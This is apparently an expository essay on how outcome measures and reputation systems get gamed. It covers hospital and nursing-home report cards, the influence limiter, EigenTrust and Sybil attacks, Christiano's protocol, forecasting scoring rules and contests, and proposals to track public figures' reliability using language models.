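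Other disagreements come from the method. Mortality in New York fell quickly after 1990, but William Ghali and colleagues (1997) found no significant difference between that fall and the one in Massachusetts, which had no report cards. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (2016), a systematic review, describes a similar result for a programme in Cleveland, where mortality declined about as fast as in the rest of Ohio. Where mortality did fall faster, hospitals were also using the new data privately to change how they worked. Shahian and colleagues (2001), in *Cardiac surgery report cards*, consider it unclear whether publication itself caused the faster decline.

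Cutler and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Dranove and colleagues because the two teams made different comparisons. Cutler and colleagues compared New York hospitals with each other, so they would not have detected a change if every hospital in the state had become more cautious about very ill patients in 1991. They also acknowledge that they could not tell whether the patients whom flagged hospitals lost went elsewhere or had no surgery. Publication may have improved the worst hospitals and also made surgery harder to get for some of the patients who needed it most.

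Public reporting has raised similar concerns about cardiogenic shock, an emergency in which the heart can't pump enough blood. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (2019) found that patients in states with public reporting were less likely to receive a device that helps the heart pump, and more likely to die in hospital. Among patients whose shock accompanied a heart attack, device use was again lower, but mortality did not differ significantly. States differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same states before and after public reporting began.

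Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on all patients with an illness, not just those who have a particular operation. In the earlier example, if B's hospital were scored on all its heart patients, refusing the ten frail ones would add two deaths to its record instead of removing three. California and Wisconsin already published mortality by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence of patient selection there. However, those report cards used less detailed data and may have had less influence on doctors.

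### Nursing homes that report their own falls

A hospital can exaggerate how ill a bypass patient was, but it would struggle to hide a death. American nursing homes have more control over their scores, because they report many of the outcomes themselves. Medicare's Care Compare website gives each home one to five stars based on inspections, staffing and 15 quality measures. One measure is the share of long-stay residents who suffer a major injury, such as a broken bone, in a fall. Medicare calculates it from assessments that the home's own staff fill in.

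In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (September 2025), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) audited these reports by matching the homes' assessments to the bills hospitals sent Medicare for treating injured residents. Hospitals have no obvious reason to hide a fall at a nursing home. Between July 2022 and June 2023, the auditors found 42,236 falls that led to a major injury and a hospital stay. The homes left out 18,369 of them (43%) from the assessments. The true number of falls is probably higher, because some hospital records don't give the cause of an injury.

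Suppose two nursing homes each have 100 long-stay residents. Six residents of the first home have serious falls, and it reports two of them. Four residents of the second have serious falls, and it reports them all. Care Compare would show 2% for the first home and 4% for the second, so the home with more falls would look twice as safe. Nationally, the auditors found that homes with published rates of 2% or less had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital records, compared with about a third for homes with rates of 5% or more. One large home in New York had 13 such falls and reported three. Its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had five stars overall.

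The relationship between low rates and missing reports would exist even if staff forgot to report falls at random, because every missing report lowers the published rate. HHS OIG did not investigate why homes failed to report. For-profit homes left out 45% of falls and government-owned homes 33%, which is consistent with a financial motive, but the share left out also ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. Homes left out 54% of falls by short-stay residents and 27% of those by long-stay residents. One innocent explanation is that staff may never learn how badly a short-stay resident was hurt if that person doesn't come back from hospital. The 27% figure is more relevant to the published long-stay rate, but missing more than a quarter of serious falls is still enough to make comparisons between homes unreliable.

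Star ratings do little to help families avoid nursing homes that underreport falls. Five-star homes failed to report 45% of falls and one-star homes 43%. An earlier audit, HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), found that home health agencies, which send staff to patients' homes, also failed to report 55% of comparable falls.

Medicare has already replaced self-reports with independent records for the staffing part of its nursing home rating. Nursing homes used to report their own staffing for the two weeks before an annual inspection, but since 2018 the rating has used daily payroll records. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable*, found that staffing in these records rose around the time of an inspection and fell afterwards. Even an accurate report for those two weeks would therefore have overstated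 how many nurses usually worked there. Payroll records make staffing harder to overstate because they cover every day of the year.

Medicare officials plan to add hospital records to the falls measure as well. Their expert panel split evenly between two versions. The narrower one would correct a fall that the home had reported as minor if hospital records showed a major injury, but a home could still avoid the correction by not reporting the fall. The broader one would also count falls that appear only in hospital records, much as the auditors did, and protects better against gaming. HHS OIG recommended that the agency that runs Medicare make homes' own reports more accurate and consider similar changes to other measures. The agency agreed, but HHS OIG still lists both recommendations as unimplemented, with an update due in January 2027. The measure will also begin to affect what Medicare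 pays nursing homes, which will give them another reason to leave falls out of their reports.

Using hospital records to count serious falls would stop nursing homes from hiding them, but the homes would still decide whom to admit. Turning away frail applicants would then become a more attractive way to keep their fall rates low, as turning away high-risk patients was for surgeons who could not hide deaths. Medicare would therefore need to track what happens to the people nursing homes refuse.

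## An algorithm that gives raters influence only as their predictions come true

The auditors who checked American nursing homes learned whose reports to trust by comparing them with hospital records. A recommender system, which predicts what its users will like, can check its raters in a similar way. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the influence limiter, an algorithm that Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007. It scores each rater by how much they have improved earlier predictions and limits their influence on later ones accordingly. Resnick and Sami proved a limit on the damage an attacker can do, even with many Sybil identities.

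### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

To reward accurate predictions, an operator needs a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The Brier score, also called the quadratic score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A rater who predicts a 70% chance that a shopper will like a kettle scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the shopper likes it and 0.7² = 0.49 if not.

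If the rater believes 70% and reports it, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. In general, someone who believes q but reports p adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty, as *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) shows using a version in which higher scores are better. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

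Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the operator used the absolute difference instead of squaring it, a rater who believed the probability was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so raters would exaggerate.

### How the influence limiter updates reputations

An operator wants to predict whether a shopper will like each of a series of products. Raters arrive one at a time. Let p be the published prediction when a rater arrives, r the prediction that the rater's opinion supports, and R the rater's reputation. The rater's influence is

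β = min(1, R),

and the published prediction moves from p to

(1 − β)p + βr.

The next rater starts from there. Once the shopper reports the outcome y, which is 1 for a product they like and 0 for one they don't, the operator changes the rater's reputation to

R + β[(p − y)² − (r − y)²].

The part in square brackets is the difference between the Brier scores of p and r. It is positive if the rater's prediction was better than the one already published. Repeating the published prediction earns nothing, so a Sybil identity can't build a reputation by agreeing with earlier raters.

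Each new rater starts with a reputation of c/n, where c is the total damage the operator will accept and n is the number of false identities it wants to guard against.

### An honest rater and an attacker with 100 identities

Suppose the operator chooses n = 100 and c = 1, so every rater starts at 0.01. One honest rater always rates each product first, when the published prediction is 50%. This rater predicts either 90% or 10% and picks the right side nine times out of ten. The table shows some of the rounds, assuming one mistake in every ten products.

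| Product | Rater's prediction | Published prediction | Does the shopper like it? | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50.4% | Yes | 0.0124 |
| 2 | 10% | 49.5% | No | 0.0154 |
| 3 | 90% | 50.6% | No | 0.0068 |
| 41 | 90% | 84.6% | Yes | 1.07 |
| 42 | 90% | 90.0% | Yes | 1.31 |

Until the reputation reaches 1, each correct prediction multiplies it by 1.24 and each mistake multiplies it by 0.44. The reputation roughly triples every ten products, and the rater has full influence from the 42nd product on.

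Suppose an attacker with 100 new identities wants to promote bad products. The published prediction for each product starts at 50%, and all 100 identities predict 100%. The damage is the resulting increase in the published prediction's squared error.

| Bad product | Published prediction | Damage | Attacker's combined reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
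| 3 | 58% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 52% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The total damage stays below 0.77 however many bad products the attacker promotes this way. Without influence limits, each product would add 0.75.

An established honest rater who arrives after the false ones can move the first product's prediction straight from 82% to 10%. This correction earns the rater 0.66 in reputation, compared with 0.24 if the prediction had been 50%.

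### The limit on damage and what it costs honest raters

Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n identities can do at most c total damage, after subtracting any improvements the attacker makes. The influence limiter meets this definition under mild technical assumptions about the attack.

The proof shows that a rater can do no more net damage than its starting reputation. A rater can lose at most β on one product, and β is never more than R, so no reputation falls below zero. The squared error is also convex, so moving the prediction a tenth of the way towards a wrong answer does at most a tenth of the damage of moving it all the way. The reputation a rater loses is therefore at least as large as the damage. In the first round of the attack, the identities lost 0.53 in reputation and did 0.42 in damage. Each identity starts with a reputation of c/n, so n identities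 can do at most c in net damage.

Because the Brier score is proper, raters maximize their future influence by predicting honestly. But honest newcomers start with the same small balance as Sybil identities, so the system wastes much of what the newcomers know. The honest rater's first 40 predictions reduced the total squared error by about 1.5 under the limits, but would have reduced it by 6.4 with full influence.

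Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). A good rater's reputation grows multiplicatively, so starting it 100 times lower adds only a fixed number of rounds. In the example, protecting against 10,000 identities instead of 100 would make the honest rater wait for about 80 products instead of 40.

*The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) shows that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. The proof uses attackers who guess at random. If 100 identities each toss a coin for every product, there is a 54% chance that at least one gets the first seven right. An operator who sees a new rater with seven correct predictions can't tell whether that person knows anything, and so has to limit the influence of informed and lucky raters alike. More false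 identities produce longer lucky streaks, so a system that had to withstand an unlimited number of identities would have to ignore every rater.

### EigenTrust and the spread of trust between peers

Other reputation systems let trust spread from one user to another instead of waiting for outcomes. The best-known example comes from file-sharing networks, where users (peers) download files directly from each other and some deliberately supply fake or broken files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) starts with a score based on each peer's own downloads. Peer i scores peer j by subtracting the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones, with negative results set to zero. Dividing that score by the total of peer i's scores for all peers gives c_ij, the share of its trust that peer i places in peer j.

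A peer's global reputation is then the trust that others place in it, weighted by their own reputations. The network calculates this by repeating

t_j ← (1 − a) Σ_i c_ij t_i + a p_j

until the values settle. Here p_j divides a fixed amount of trust among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and a is the weight they get.

Suppose Ann is the only pre-trusted peer. She gives 90% of her trust to Bob and 10% to Xavier, who once sent her a good file. Bob trusts only Ann. Xavier and his accomplice Yves trust only each other. If a is zero, some trust passes from Ann to Xavier at every step and none comes back, so Xavier and Yves end up with all of it. If a is 0.2, they end up with 19%.

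Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations. When 40% of peers were malicious and worked together, about 87% of downloads were fake without the reputation system and about 10% with it. Half of that 10% came from honest users' mistakes, which the simulation assumed occurred at a rate of 5%.

Attackers did better when they also supplied genuine files. When malicious peers sent genuine files half of the time, 28% of all downloads were fake. In another attack, some malicious peers supplied only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices who supplied fakes. The group could cause 5,000 fake downloads with about 400 genuine uploads, while attackers who each supplied both kinds of file needed more than 1,000 genuine uploads to do the same. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues also report that EigenTrust performs poorly against this attack.

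The attack works because EigenTrust assumes that peers who send good files also give honest opinions. It checks the files but not whether recommended peers turn out to be reliable. The influence limiter would reduce the spies' influence for each accomplice they endorsed.

### Cheng and Friedman's theorem on symmetric reputation

The more basic reason EigenTrust needs pre-trusted peers is that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities, as Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005. A symmetric function uses only the pattern of who trusts whom and ignores who the users are, so reputations are, as Traupman puts it, "invariant under relabeling of nodes".

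Symmetry is a weakness because an attacker can copy the whole market. In a marketplace with 100 traders, the lowest-ranked trader creates 100 false accounts and makes them rate each other exactly as the real traders do. A symmetric function has to give each copy the same reputation as its original, so one of the attacker's accounts ties for first place. Ratings computed from payment flows have the same weakness if a single owner can make many accounts pay each other.

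Loiseau notes that the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one extra identity. The theorem implies that the standard symmetric form of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, cannot be Sybil-proof.

Asymmetric functions can escape the theorem by measuring trust from a chosen starting point. One treats trust as water flowing through pipes from a particular buyer and scores each seller by the largest flow that can reach them. Adding extra identities behind an attacker can't increase the flow that reaches the attacker, but the attacker may still rise in the ranking by reducing other people's flow. PathRank, which ranks people by their shortest chain of trust from the starting point, prevents this as well. The influence limiter's starting point is the shopper, because only the shopper's own verdicts can raise a reputation, and a copied network doesn't supply those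 verdicts.

### Christiano's protocol for users who rarely meet

The influence limiter needs many ratings from the same person, but in a large marketplace a buyer may never see the same reviewer twice. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) addresses this problem. In its model, one user in each period decides whether to interact with a resource, such as a seller or a film. Interacting brings a payoff between −1 and 1. Most users in the model can be malicious, and they can coordinate their attacks.

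An earlier version, Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, also covers users who deal with each other and gives an explicit guarantee. The benchmark for a group of honest users is what they would have earned by always dealing with each other and with nobody else. With N users, T rounds and payoffs between −ρ and ρ, the group's expected total falls short of the benchmark by at most a constant times

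ρ(NT²)^(1/3).

If there are k = T/N rounds per user and a share α of users are honest, the shortfall per honest user is at most of the order of ρk^(2/3)/α, regardless of the size of the community. With eight times as many rounds per user, this maximum is four times as large, so the maximum per round halves. Christiano also proves that any protocol must sometimes have a total shortfall of the order of ρ(NT)^(1/2), which is smaller than this algorithm's maximum total but still grows with the number of users.

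The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once. Fans of horror films and fans of musicals can use the same system, and each group does nearly as well as if it had excluded everyone with different tastes.

The protocol keeps a table of probabilities, one for each pair of users, and starts them all at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm uses the payoffs so far to choose a "cut" C and a "join" J for each pair, and changes the pair's probability P to

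P − CP + J(1 − P).

A cut of 0.25 lowers a probability of 0.8 to 0.6, and a join of 0.25 raises it to 0.85.

The proof is by contradiction and doesn't require identifying who is honest. If an honest group were earning far less than its benchmark, it would have done much better under a fixed adjustment that linked all its members to each other and cut them off from outsiders. But the learning algorithm does nearly as well as any fixed adjustment of this kind, so no honest group can fall far below its benchmark.

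Two people who interact may get unequal payoffs, as when one does the other a favour. Christiano handles this with an internal currency. After each interaction, the protocol moves currency between the two people until payoff plus change in log wealth is the same for both. Suppose a favour lowers Alice's payoff by 0.1 and raises Bob's by 0.3. If both have a wealth of 1, Bob pays about 0.20 and the favour counts as a gain of 0.08 for each. If Bob has already run his wealth down to 0.2 while Alice has 1.8, he pays only 0.06, and the same favour counts as a loss of 0.07 for each. The protocol then becomes less likely to match others with Bob, although he never runs out of currency.

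The guarantee may become useful only after a great many rounds. Suppose half of all users are honest, and each favour subtracts 1 from the total payoff and has a 50% chance of adding 3. Honest users who knew each other would gain 0.25 per round on average. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the shortfall, but if it were 1, the guaranteed gain would be negative until there had been about 13,800 rounds per user. The protocol might do much better in practice, since the guarantee covers the worst case.

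The learning algorithm also takes a lot of computation, because it solves an optimisation problem over a table with 3N rows and 3N columns, or nine trillion entries for a million users. Christiano notes that EigenTrust is far more efficient, though vulnerable to manipulation, and suggests that a future protocol might combine the two. He also acknowledges that his protocol needs a central planner, doesn't always give honest users a reason to follow it, and only filters proposed deals. A buyer can use it to decide whether to accept one seller's offer, but not to choose the best of hundreds of sellers.

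Under Christiano's protocol, each Sybil identity can still increase the honest users' total shortfall by up to about ρk^(2/3), so the operator has to make identities hard to get.

### Missing, late and dishonest outcomes

The influence limiter lowers a rater's reputation for a false rating only when the shopper reports an outcome, which helps attackers who want to hurt a rival. If the 100 new identities all predict 0% for a rival's good product, its published prediction falls from 50% to 18%. The shopper then probably won't buy it, so there is no outcome to report and the attackers keep their reputations for the next product. This is the selective labels problem again, and random trials would reduce it, though that approach has drawbacks. Resnick and Sami list selection bias among the problems they had not yet solved.

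Delayed outcomes cause a similar problem. If the attackers promote ten bad products before the first outcome arrives, they can use their starting reputations ten times and cause total damage of 4.2, above the limit of 1. The operator could prevent this by setting aside the reputation a rater uses on each product until its outcome is known. Honest newcomers would then have to wait too, possibly for decades if the outcome were the repayment of a loan.

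The algorithm also needs honest reports of outcomes. A shopper who receives personal recommendations has little reason to lie, because false reports would make the next recommendations worse. But few shoppers will review the 40 products it takes to benefit much from a new rater. Pooling the outcomes of many shoppers would be faster, but an attacker could open shopper accounts and confirm its own false ratings. Resnick and Sami leave it to future research to find a safe way to combine outcomes from different people.

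### Building up a reputation in order to spend it

An attacker can also rate honestly for a while and then use that reputation for one valuable lie. The influence limiter makes it harder to build a reputation on products that are easy to predict, because a rater who raises a correct prediction from 95% to 100% gains almost none. But a rater gains more from products that nobody else has rated. Suppose the honest rater in the first table is an attacker, and the first 41 products cost $5 each. The attacker now has full influence and raises the prediction for a bad $2,000 laptop from 50% to 100%.

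This does 0.75 in damage, while the earlier ratings reduced the squared error by about 1.7. The shopper got better predictions overall but may have lost far more money on the laptop than the other ratings saved. The theorem still holds, because it limits net damage over all products and gives every product the same weight.

An operator could instead multiply each error by the product's price and limit influence so that no rater can do more damage in dollars than their balance covers. The attacker would then need about 2,500 honest ratings of $5 products to gain full influence over the laptop's prediction. Honest raters of cheap products would need just as many, so the operator would have to rely mainly on people who had already rated expensive products.

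Price weights don't help when the operator can't tell which transaction is dangerous. Kamvar and colleagues describe a peer who sends a virus once in every 100 downloads and genuine files the rest of the time, and they acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't address this case. A 99% success rate may be excellent for music files but unacceptable for software.

The influence limiter also scores raters only on the immediate change they make to a prediction. A recommender system usually combines ratings by a known formula, so an attacker may be able to submit a rating that does no immediate harm but distorts how the system interprets later ones. Traders in prediction markets can try something similar by misleading other traders and profiting from their mistakes, but Resnick and Sami consider the risk greater in recommender systems because a formula is easier to anticipate than people are.

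### Use outside research

No large marketplace appears to have announced that it uses the influence limiter or Christiano's protocol. The National Science Foundation (2008) awarded $465,013 to a University of Michigan project on manipulation-resistant recommendations. The project planned to publish its algorithms and simulation software and to develop a way of recommending job candidates, especially those without formal credentials. Researchers are still proposing new designs, such as the one in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026).

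Some of these ideas are widely used. Forecasting tournaments rank people by proper scoring rules, and PageRank spreads reputation through links much as EigenTrust spreads it through downloads. Prediction markets are the most similar to the influence limiter. Traders gain or lose money according to how they change the market's forecast, and those who are often wrong run out of money to move it. But a trader can always deposit more money, while a rater under the influence limiter can gain influence only by improving predictions or opening new accounts.

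## Track records of forecasters and public figures

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* People could not tell from the analysts' credentials whom to believe. A record of past predictions might help them decide, if accurate forecasters stay accurate and nobody can build a good record without being accurate.

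### Whether forecasting skill lasts

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, one of five research teams in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran the tournament. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader leaving office by a given date. After the first year, the project named its most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams with each other.

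In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between a person's accuracy in one year and the next. Someone two standard deviations above average one year could therefore expect to be about 1.3 above it the next. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%, compared with 2% expected by luck alone. They had better teammates by then, which may explain some of that persistence. The questions had clear deadlines, mostly within about a year, so a good record on them doesn't show that someone can foresee the effects of a new technology in 2050.

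Telling a forecaster's skill from luck takes many questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that an outcome shows only whether an event happened, not whether 70% was the right probability. If the true probability of every event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score just 0.01 better than one who says 60%. That advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 questions.

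Even careful contests can end without a clear winner. In summer 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935, so chance could easily explain the lead. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

### Easy questions and copied forecasts

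The Brier score rewards honesty on any single question, but forecasters can often choose which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows how this choice distorts a forecaster's average score. Someone who correctly reports that an event has probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is highest, and therefore worst, at 50%. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 can therefore protect it by skipping every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even when they know that probability exactly.

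Comparing each forecaster with the crowd on the same question only partly removes the incentive to skip questions. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster correctly says 0%, the forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.0025. Good forecasters usually beat the crowd by much more, so answering that question would lower their average improvement. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring everyone to answer every question, or filling in the crowd's forecast wherever someone leaves a blank.

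If a forecasting site adds up scores instead of averaging them, forecasters gain by answering every question and copying the crowd when they know nothing. Suppose two people forecast 60% and 100%, and a third copies their average of 80%. If the event happens, the copier's Brier score is 0.04 and the others average 0.08. If it doesn't, the copier gets 0.64 and the others average 0.68. Lower scores are better, so the copier beats the average by 0.04 either way. Lawsen or Sempere, one of whom was among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, judged that copying the crowd could take a newcomer into the top 100 within months.

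Copying matters more now that AI systems can forecast thousands of questions with little effort. ForecastBench, a public test of AI and human forecasters, gives them the current market price for some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions had done worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, also found that leading language models added almost nothing to a liquid market's price, while superforecasters added far more in the one round with human data.

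Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, which makes them very useful for questions without a market price. When a market price exists, a good Brier score may mostly reflect information already in that price, so the fairer test is how much the forecaster improves on it. The influence limiter applies the same test to raters.

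### Exaggerating to win first place

A prize for the best score creates another problem, because forecasters then try to finish first rather than maximize their expected score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with one event and two forecasters. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and knows that Ben will forecast 90%.

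Suppose Ann thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and Ben's forecast is between 80% and 95%. If Ann reports 80%, she beats Ben only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95%, she beats him if the event happens, which raises her chance to 80%. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18, but the prize depends only on beating Ben. Ben could respond by reporting 99%, and the organiser would then have two forecasts that neither Ann nor Ben believes.

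Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict college basketball games, told the data-science site that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions and 30 other players. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them honestly and 17.3% of the time when exaggerating on two questions. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled honest forecasters were less likely to reach the top five than unskilled ones, whose wild guesses were sometimes all correct. Longer contests reduce the incentive to exaggerate because a few lucky guesses matter less.

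### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a single event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n)(R − average R of the others),

where R is 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls according to how their score compares with the rest. Ann can't change the other forecasters' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which means saying what she believes.

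| According to Ann's beliefs | She says 80% | She says 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.160 | 0.183 |
| Chance of winning if the best score wins | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of winning the lottery | 50.5% | 49.4% |

The lottery encourages honest forecasts, but the best forecaster often loses. Even if Ann's 80% is exactly right, her chance of winning is close to 50%. With 100 forecasters, even the best has at most a 2% chance.

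For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. But this can take many questions. Suppose one person forecasts 50% for every toss of a coin and another forecasts 70%. The first would need about 70 tosses to have a 95% chance of the better total score if both forecast honestly and there were no lottery, but about 1,700 tosses to have the same chance of winning the most lotteries.

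The lottery also needs reliable identity checks, because someone who enters a contest of 100 people under 100 extra names gets about half the tickets. Ordinary contests have a different Sybil problem. A forecaster can use false accounts to post terrible forecasts and so look better relative to the average.

### Scoring faults on real platforms

Until at least 2021, the public site Good Judgment Open used a scoring rule that wasn't proper. The rule averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, so if a question closed early, the first few forecasts made up the whole score.

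Suppose a minister has a 10% chance of resigning in two weeks' time and will otherwise stay all year. If the minister resigns, the forecast p for those two weeks is all that counts. If not, it counts for only 2 of 52 weeks, and the forecaster can say 0% for the rest. The expected penalty is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p².

This is lowest at p = 74%, where it is 0.026, compared with 0.081 for an honest forecast of 10%. Sempere and Lawsen cite a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where early forecasts looked too high in this way. They don't think the forecasters did this deliberately. The remedy is to weight each day by the question's planned length, as Metaculus already did.

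The flaw also bears on the original evidence for superforecasters. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem during the IARPA tournament, but other participants voted against fixing it. The flaw is unlikely to account for Good Judgment's success. In Sempere and Lawsen's worked examples, exploiting it improved the score by about 10% to 20%, while Good Judgment reported that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

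Metaculus overhauled its scores in late 2023. Since then, its tournaments have scored each forecaster against the others on the same questions and divided prize money in proportion to the square of the total score. This spreads the money more widely than three fixed prizes would, but it still rewards gambling. In a large contest, a forecaster with an even chance of scoring 0 or 180 points can expect more prize money than one certain to score 100, because the squared score averages 16,200 instead of 10,000.

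Prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had begun to comment less, especially in tournaments with prize money. Some people may even spread false information. In 2017 a dubious poll put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, and on the prediction market PredictIt the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63.

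### Forethought's proposal for tracking reliability

Most public figures never enter a forecasting contest, but they make many checkable claims. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, proposes "reliability tracking", using language models to check such claims. The system would collect a person's public statements, take a sample, and sort the claims into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with later events, and promises with what the person did and when. Readers would see a rating for each type of claim in their browser, with a warning for unreliable speakers, and could look up how the system reached each rating.

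Forethought estimates that checking one claim would take thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and that a useful record needs between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. Assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. By comparison, an expert who checked forecasting questions for Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes per question. At that rate, checking 1,000 claims would take more than 200 hours.

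The proposal recommends separate records for each topic over one general reputation, which mixes different abilities and is easier to game. Suppose a commentator gets 90 of 100 football predictions and 10 of 40 inflation predictions right. The overall record of 71% is misleading on both subjects, and the commentator can raise it by making more football predictions. The drawback of separate records is that each topic has fewer claims. Forty predictions are enough to reveal a very poor record, but far too few to rank two reasonably good economists.

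### Vague, deleted and dull statements

Forethought tentatively suggests scoring vague claims by averaging over their plausible interpretations. This would reward vagueness. Suppose one analyst says that a bank "faces trouble" and another says that it will fail. The bank's shares then fall sharply, but it survives. If the system interprets "faces trouble" as "the shares will fall" and "the bank will fail", with equal weight, the first analyst gets half a point and the second gets none. If the bank had failed, both would have got a full point, so the vague analyst never does worse than the precise one.

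Real predictions are often this vague. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, includes a guess that "the RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed" by December 2026. RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI systems improving AI systems. To score this guess, a reputation system would need a definition of a closed loop and a probability for "probably". If the prediction fails, its Brier score is 0.36 with "probably" read as 60% and 0.81 with it read as 90%. The system would do better to leave such claims unscored and publish the share of a person's predictions that were too vague to check.

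Forethought suggests tracking who deletes their statements. A count of deletions is a poor measure, because some people routinely delete old posts and others remove a mistake to stop it spreading. The system should instead save each claim when it appears and score it whether or not it stays online. Someone who knew about this could still make rash predictions only in private.

Forethought also worries that people will protect their records by saying only what is obviously true, and suggests measuring who makes interesting claims. But if a language model rates how interesting claims are, speakers can try to raise their scores with odd opinions. Measuring improvement on the prevailing forecast would be harder to game. If the crowd gives an event a 98% chance and a commentator gives it 99%, the commentator's squared error is only 0.0003 lower than the crowd's when the event happens. If the crowd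 gives it 20% and the commentator gives it 60%, the commentator's squared error is 0.48 lower if the event happens and 0.32 higher if it doesn't.

Markets cover only a few of the things public figures talk about, but an AI forecaster could easily supply a baseline for the rest. It would have to forecast when the claim appears, because a later model's training data may include the outcome.

### How accurately language models judge claims

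Parts of this system already exist. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* can use a tool called ORCA to find every podcast appearance by a particular person, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Surfacing the Story*. Finding the right claim within a long conversation is a separate task. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) note in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise the fact-check. For example, if the system drops "unless interest rates fall" from a prediction, it may correctly grade a prediction the speaker never made.

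The best results are for using AI to judge what happened. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an AI agent look up the answers to 1,499 forecasting questions and used a different model to settle disagreements. An expert checked 100 answers and found four errors: two wrong outcomes and two questions that the agents should have declared unanswerable. The estimated error rate is about 5%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

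Random errors of that size would do little harm. A person who is right 90% of the time would appear to be right 86% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time would appear to be right 59% of the time. But the agents had unusually clear questions. The researchers started with 14,073 and kept only about one in nine, after other agents had checked that they were unambiguous and that an agent could find the answers. Politicians' statements don't go through this kind of screening.

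Models often disagree about ordinary claims. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking company, asked five leading models to rate 1,000 user-submitted claims on a five-point scale from true to false. The models disagreed on 63% of them. This figure overstates the disagreement because it includes cases where ratings differed by only one point, but a public figure could still reasonably object to a rating that depends on which model produces it.

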